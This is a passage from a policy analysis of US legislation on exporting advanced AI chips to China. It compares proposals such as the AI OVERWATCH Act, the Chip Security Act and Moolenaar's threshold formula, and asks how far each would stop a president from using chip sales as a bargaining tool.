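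The UAE also has less reason than China to fear a cutoff. It is an American defence partner and its chips serve American companies, so a cutoff is less likely and would be harder for Washington to sustain. Emirati officials can therefore accept a dependence that Beijing would consider reckless. Malaysia has no comparable partnership and has just seen how quickly the rules can change, which may be why it wants systems from both the United States and China.

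Chinese chips are the most likely substitute for American ones in both the UAE and Malaysia. The two countries will depend on American chips only as long as Huawei has too few good chips to export, and restrictions on selling memory and chipmaking machines to China probably do more to prolong that shortage than Nvidia's sales in the Gulf do.

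## What rules would take chip sales out of deal-making?

A president can use chip sales as a bargaining tool because the law lets BIS approve or refuse almost any licence. In early December 2026 Congress was close to removing part of that discretion by banning sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. Most other proposals would leave the president free to bargain, although some would slow him down or make him do it in public.

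| Proposal | What it would do | Could a determined president still trade? |
|---|---|---|
| Notice to Congress (AI OVERWATCH Act, for chips like the H200) | Give Congress 30 days to block a licence | Yes, with just over a third of one chamber behind him |
| Mandatory denial (same act, for Blackwell-class chips) | Forbid all licences | Not while the ban lasts |
| Krishnamoorthi's 2025 bill | Require a new law for each shipment | Only if both chambers agree |
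| GAIN AI Act | Put American buyers first | Yes, once they have their chips |
| Chip Security Act | Track chips abroad | Yes |
| Moolenaar's formula | Limit the power and number of chips | Yes, by changing the formula or the estimates behind it |
| Renting instead of selling | Keep the chips under American control | Yes, and more easily than with sales |

### Two groups of chips

Brian Mast, the Republican chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced the AI OVERWATCH Act eleven days after Trump announced the H200 sales. Bloomberg Government's *Congress Revisits Export Curbs After Trump’s H200 Approval* (2025) reported that House Republicans wanted to oversee chip exports the way Congress oversees arms sales. Mast's committee approved a revised version on 21 January 2026 by 42 votes to 2.

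That version divides AI chips into two groups, as Khawam explains. "Covered" chips include the H200. Before licensing one for China, BIS would have to notify two congressional committees and wait 30 days, during which Congress could pass a joint resolution blocking the sale. BIS would have to refuse every application to send the more powerful "restricted" chips to China, and the president could not waive that rule.

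In June Mast proposed similar wording as an amendment to the annual defence policy bill. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) restricts any data-centre chip with a TPP of 21,000 or more, the same threshold as the January BIS rule. That would rule out the weakened Blackwell that Trump had suggested selling, since a B300 at half its performance would still have a TPP of 28,000.

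A second test is meant to stop Nvidia from designing chips to fit just under the limit. Any data-centre chip that first goes on sale after 1 January 2026 counts as restricted if its TPP is 4,800 or more. This test does not count memory bandwidth, so Nvidia could design another chip with modest processing performance and fast memory, like the H20, and sell it after 30 days' notice. The amendment also leaves out chips that are not designed or marketed for data centres, so the three million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards that Chinese companies reportedly ordered in 2026 may fall outside both groups.

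For covered chips, BIS would have to certify that the buyer does not support China's military, intelligence or surveillance services, even indirectly, and that the sale will not harm the American lead in installed computing power. An honest official would struggle to certify either, because BIS approved Tencent and Alibaba as buyers in 2026 although both are on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies, and every chip sent to China reduces the American lead a little. But these officials work for the president, and courts can rarely review BIS's decisions, so a president who wants a deal can probably get the certifications.

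### What happened with arms sales

The Arms Export Control Act has required similar notice of major arms sales since 1976. FDD Action (2026), the lobbying arm of a Washington think tank that takes a hard line on China, cited the act's record in support of Mast's bill. But members of Congress have introduced about 300 resolutions to block arms sales, according to Khawam, and none has stopped a sale.

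A joint resolution needs the president's signature, and a president who has just agreed to a sale will veto it. Overriding a veto takes two thirds of both chambers, so he can save the deal with the votes of 34 of the 100 senators. The timetable in Mast's amendment makes blocking a sale even harder. Congress has to enact the resolution within the 30 days, and the Constitution gives the president ten of them, not counting Sundays, to decide on a veto. That leaves less than three weeks for the first votes and the override. Mast's amendment also lacks the arms export law's procedure for senators to force a vote, so party leaders could let the time run out.

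Congress does most of its real oversight of arms sales before it receives the formal notice. The State Department shows the relevant committees a proposed sale in confidence, typically 20 to 40 days ahead. If the chair or the senior minority member of a committee objects, the department usually holds the sale back until they settle the matter, though no law requires it to. Administrations go along with this to avoid a public quarrel over a foreign partner, and because Congress might otherwise pass stricter laws.

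Such holds would be a much stronger check on chip sales than resolutions, because a single objector is enough. Mast and Elizabeth Warren, who both oppose selling the H200, would be among the few people entitled to place one. But the Trump administration ignored a hold in February 2025 and went ahead with $8 billion in arms sales to Israel. Khawam doubts that the same informal cooperation would develop around a bill meant to restrain an administration that opposes it. Holds would also let members of Congress bargain, because a senator could lift one in return for something unrelated.

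Even without a successful resolution, the notice would make quick deals harder. In August 2025 the Commerce Department licensed the H20 two days after Huang agreed to pay. The H20's memory is fast enough to make it a covered chip under Mast's amendment, which extends the wait to 60 days in late summer. Had the amendment been in force, BIS could not have issued those licences until October, and Congress would have had the applications in the meantime. The delay would also make a promise of chips worth less to Beijing, which couldn't be sure they would arrive.

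The U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026), which Republican Jim Banks introduced with Warren and others in April, kept the 30-day notice but left out the resolution of disapproval. The omission matters little, since Congress can pass a law against a sale even if no earlier law provides for it.

According to Congress.wiki, Krishnamoorthi's bill of August 2025 would bar advanced AI chips from going to China unless the Commerce Department approved the sale after a security review and Congress then passed a joint resolution allowing that particular shipment. The president could still trade chips in a deal, but he would need a majority in both chambers, whereas under Mast's procedure he needs only a third of one chamber to protect a deal he has made.

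### Eighteen months

An earlier bill showed how easily such rules can disappear. The GAIN AI Act, also from Banks, would have made chipmakers offer advanced chips to American customers before exporting them to China. The Senate passed it in 2025, but negotiators dropped it from that year's final defence bill after lobbying by Nvidia and the White House. Its main idea survived in the January 2026 BIS rule, as Banks's office noted in a release that WBIW published as *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026), but BIS can drop that requirement at will. Even as law, the act would have limited bargaining only during a shortage, because the president could have traded any chips left once American buyers had enough.

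In July 2026 Senate negotiators put the AI OVERWATCH Act into their version of the next defence bill, together with the Chip Security Act and the MATCH Act, which would restrict sales of chipmaking machines by allied countries. They shortened the ban on the best chips from two years to 18 months, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), a press report that Senator Jim Banks' office republished.

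Banks presented the ban as support for Trump, since the administration already refused to license Blackwell chips for China. Putting the policy into law constrains the president only if he wants to change it. But negotiators shortened the ban from two years to 18 months, and that could matter a good deal. If Trump signs the bill by the end of December 2026, the ban will expire around the end of June 2028, leaving him almost seven months in office without it. A two-year ban would have left him about three weeks.

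By mid-2028 the best American chips will probably be about twice as fast as today's, if they keep improving at the rate Del Sozzo and colleagues measured. A president could then offer Beijing a Blackwell as an outdated chip, much as Lutnick described the H20. Beijing also knows roughly when the ban will end and may wait until then.

Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026) describes the terms that negotiators had reached by early December. Congress would have 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips. The bill would also deal with Chinese companies' remote use of chips in overseas data centres. Under the MATCH Act, allies would have 150 days to align their controls, and companies such as the Dutch machine maker ASML would need American permission to service restricted machines in China. An earlier draft would have banned the servicing outright.

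The U.S. House of Representatives' final version of the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), dated 8 December, includes all three bills. The next day, The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reported that Congress was on track to pass them within days. A defence bill is hard for a president to veto. Trump vetoed one in December 2020, and Congress overrode him, the only time it did so in his first term.

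### The hearing and the survey

Huang's testimony to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December probably made the chip bills harder to remove from the defense bill, and had less to do with getting them in. The Business Times reports that support for stricter controls grew after senators from both parties questioned him about smuggling. But the bills had been in the Senate's draft since July, and the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, had endorsed them before the hearing began. His was the last approval the negotiators needed, and Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) cites Politico's report that he had not signalled support before.

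The hearing may affect the administration more directly. Mollman and Feldman (2026) report in *Jensen Huang hearing* that the committee authorised a subpoena for Lutnick in case he does not appear voluntarily on 17 December. Senators could then question him under oath about how the administration decided on the sales.

Supporters of the bills also cite public opinion. In the Ronald Reagan Institute's 2026 defence survey, 64 percent of respondents said American semiconductor trade policy should prioritise preventing China from gaining a military advantage in advanced AI, while 24 percent chose letting American firms sell their technology abroad, according to IANS's *Republican Senator says US must pass chip export-control law now* (2026). The wording implies that the two goals conflict, which defenders of the sales deny. When asked directly whether the government should strictly limit sales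 of the most advanced AI chips to China, 57 percent supported limits and 36 percent opposed them.

Banks mixed up the two poll questions when telling an audience that "over 60 per cent" of Americans were against sending China the best chips. A clear majority still supports limits. But the questions IANS reports were about priorities and the most advanced chips, so they don't measure what Americans think of selling an older chip like the H200, or of charging for it.

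### Tracking chips

The Chip Security Act would require exporters to track advanced chips abroad and report any that buyers had diverted or tampered with. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved its version 42–0 in March 2026, according to Roll Call. Under the December terms that Faisal describes, the Commerce Department could require monitoring of a company's inventory instead of location tracking.

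Tracking chips would make smuggling harder, but it would not restrict what a president may sell or what he may ask for in return. It could even encourage deals. Critics of the H200 licences argued that BIS could not tell where the chips would end up, and a president with tracking data could answer part of that objection. He could also make more precise threats if he knew which companies were using the chips.

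### Moolenaar's formula

Moolenaar proposed replacing case-by-case decisions with a formula. In the August 2025 letter to Lutnick published by the House Select Committee on the CCP, he called it a "rolling technical threshold". American companies could sell China chips that were at most marginally better than the best China can make in commercial quantities. BIS would compare the chips on processing performance, performance density, memory bandwidth and the speed of links between chips, all measures it already uses. It would set the threshold using a yearly assessment by the US intelligence agencies.

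He added a second limit, on quantity. China's total AI compute, from its own production and from imports, could not exceed 10 percent of America's. Moolenaar wrote that American companies were deploying about 14 million AI chips in 2025, and cited a Commerce Department projection that Huawei would make at most 200,000. If every chip counts the same and the cap applies to one year's chips, it would have allowed imports of

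10% × 14 million − 200,000 = 1.2 million chips

If the permitted chips were 10 percent better than Huawei's 910C, 1.2 million of them would have had the processing performance of about a million H200s. By his own figures, Moolenaar's cap, which sounds much stricter than the January 2026 BIS rule, would have let in slightly more compute than Egan and Sanders expected from that rule, though in weaker chips.

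The result changes completely with the estimate of Chinese production.

| Estimate of China's output in 2025 | Imports allowed under a cap of 1.4 million chips |
|---|---|
| 200,000 (Commerce Department, Huawei only) | 1.2 million |
| 812,000 (IDC, Huawei only) | 588,000 |
| 1.65 million (IDC, all Chinese makers) | None |

IDC's figures overstate Chinese compute because they include weaker cards, but counting rented and smuggled chips would tighten Moolenaar's cap again. If the American lead in 2027 is six to one, as Rhodium Group expects, China will be well over the cap, and BIS could not license any sales. At twelve to one, Rhodium's figure for stricter enforcement, the cap would allow China's total compute to grow by a fifth.

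A president who wanted to sell more chips could therefore look for a lower estimate of what China makes. The intelligence agencies answer to him, although pressuring their analysts is riskier than telling BIS to approve a licence. He would hardly need a lower estimate if the formula were only a BIS policy, as Moolenaar proposed, because BIS could rewrite it as quickly as it rewrote its H200 policy. The formula would restrain a president only if Congress put it into law and specified which chips to count.

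The two limits also work against each other over time. As Chinese chips improve, the threshold rises and American companies can sell better chips. But as China makes more chips, it uses up its 10 percent, and American companies can sell fewer. Exports would shrink just as Huawei had enough chips to supply customers that Nvidia could win over. Moolenaar can't have intended this, since he also wants China to depend on American hardware.

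### Renting the chips out

Moolenaar would apply the same threshold to chips that Chinese customers rent from American cloud companies. The companies would check their customers, log each job, and turn away military users and anyone training a frontier model. Renting is safer than selling because a customer can be cut off. But that also makes renting a poor way to keep chips out of deal-making, since a president can offer, suspend and restore access as often as he likes.

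Renting could also become a way around the ban on Blackwell sales. Mast's amendment controls which companies receive the chips, but not who uses them over a network. It would let trusted American cloud companies install chips in most countries without a licence, as long as they kept most of their computing power in the United States. The remote-access rule of November 2026 restricts Chinese use of such data centres, but BIS issued the rule and can withdraw it. A president who could no longer offer Beijing Blackwell chips might offer to relax that rule. How far the defence bill prevents this depends on whether its language on remote access, which the Republican senator Dave McCormick backed, binds the administration or only authorises it to act.

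### The money

Neither Mast's amendment nor Banks's April bill bans the government from taking a share of the sales. Existing law bans licence fees, but few of the people it protects have both the standing and the desire to sue. Congress could give competitors of the licensed companies the right to sue over such charges. It could also ban tariffs that fall mainly on goods passing through the country, like the one on the H200.

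That would stop the government from selling licences to Nvidia, but not from trading them to Beijing for concessions. A payment leaves a record, but a president can license chips in the same month that China releases magnets and deny that the two are connected.

### The case for leaving the president free

Sacks objected to Mast's bill in January 2026, replying "Correct" to a social media post that described it as an attack on the president's authority. This legal argument is weak because the president's authority over exports comes from Congress. Congress has taken back such decisions before, as with satellites in 1999, and no court has struck down the notice procedure for arms sales.

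Khawam's practical objection is better. He warns that a ban reflects the dangers of one moment and can outlast them, because repealing a law takes more effort than leaving it alone. Most commercial satellites stayed under the stricter rules for 15 years. He prefers notice and informal holds, even for the most advanced chips, so that a president can quietly withdraw a sale that Congress dislikes. But he concedes that this requires an administration willing to listen. An expiry date also helps avoid an outdated ban, so the 18-month limit may be wiser than it looks, even though it leaves Trump free to approve sales in his last months in office.

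Industry groups led by the Information Technology Industry Council, whose members include Nvidia, AMD, OpenAI and Google, raised a different concern in a letter to congressional leaders on 3 September 2026. According to Roll Call, they wrote that the Chip Security Act would reinforce "the perception that U.S. products and services cannot be trusted". Anthropic, which competes with Chinese AI developers, did not join the lobbying. The groups have some evidence for their concern, since Beijing used the idea of location tracking against the H20. But foreign buyers have watched Washington stop sales without warning and then resume them for a fee, and a fixed rule would at least be easier to plan around.

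The strongest reason to let the president approve chip sales is that he may need something to trade. If China again stopped exporting magnets, American factories would have to close while Congress debated, and chips are among the few things Beijing might want in return for resuming exports. But the economist Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that a negotiator can gain from being unable to concede. Beijing has less reason to hold back magnets in the hope of getting Blackwell chips if Trump has no power to license them.

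A ban has the same effect on American demands, because Washington can't use Blackwell chips to win a concession if it can't promise to deliver them. To use China's dependence on American chips as leverage, someone must have the power to approve sales. The defence bill leaves the president that power over the H200, which Beijing has mostly kept out of China, but removes it until 2028 for the chips Chinese companies would want most.
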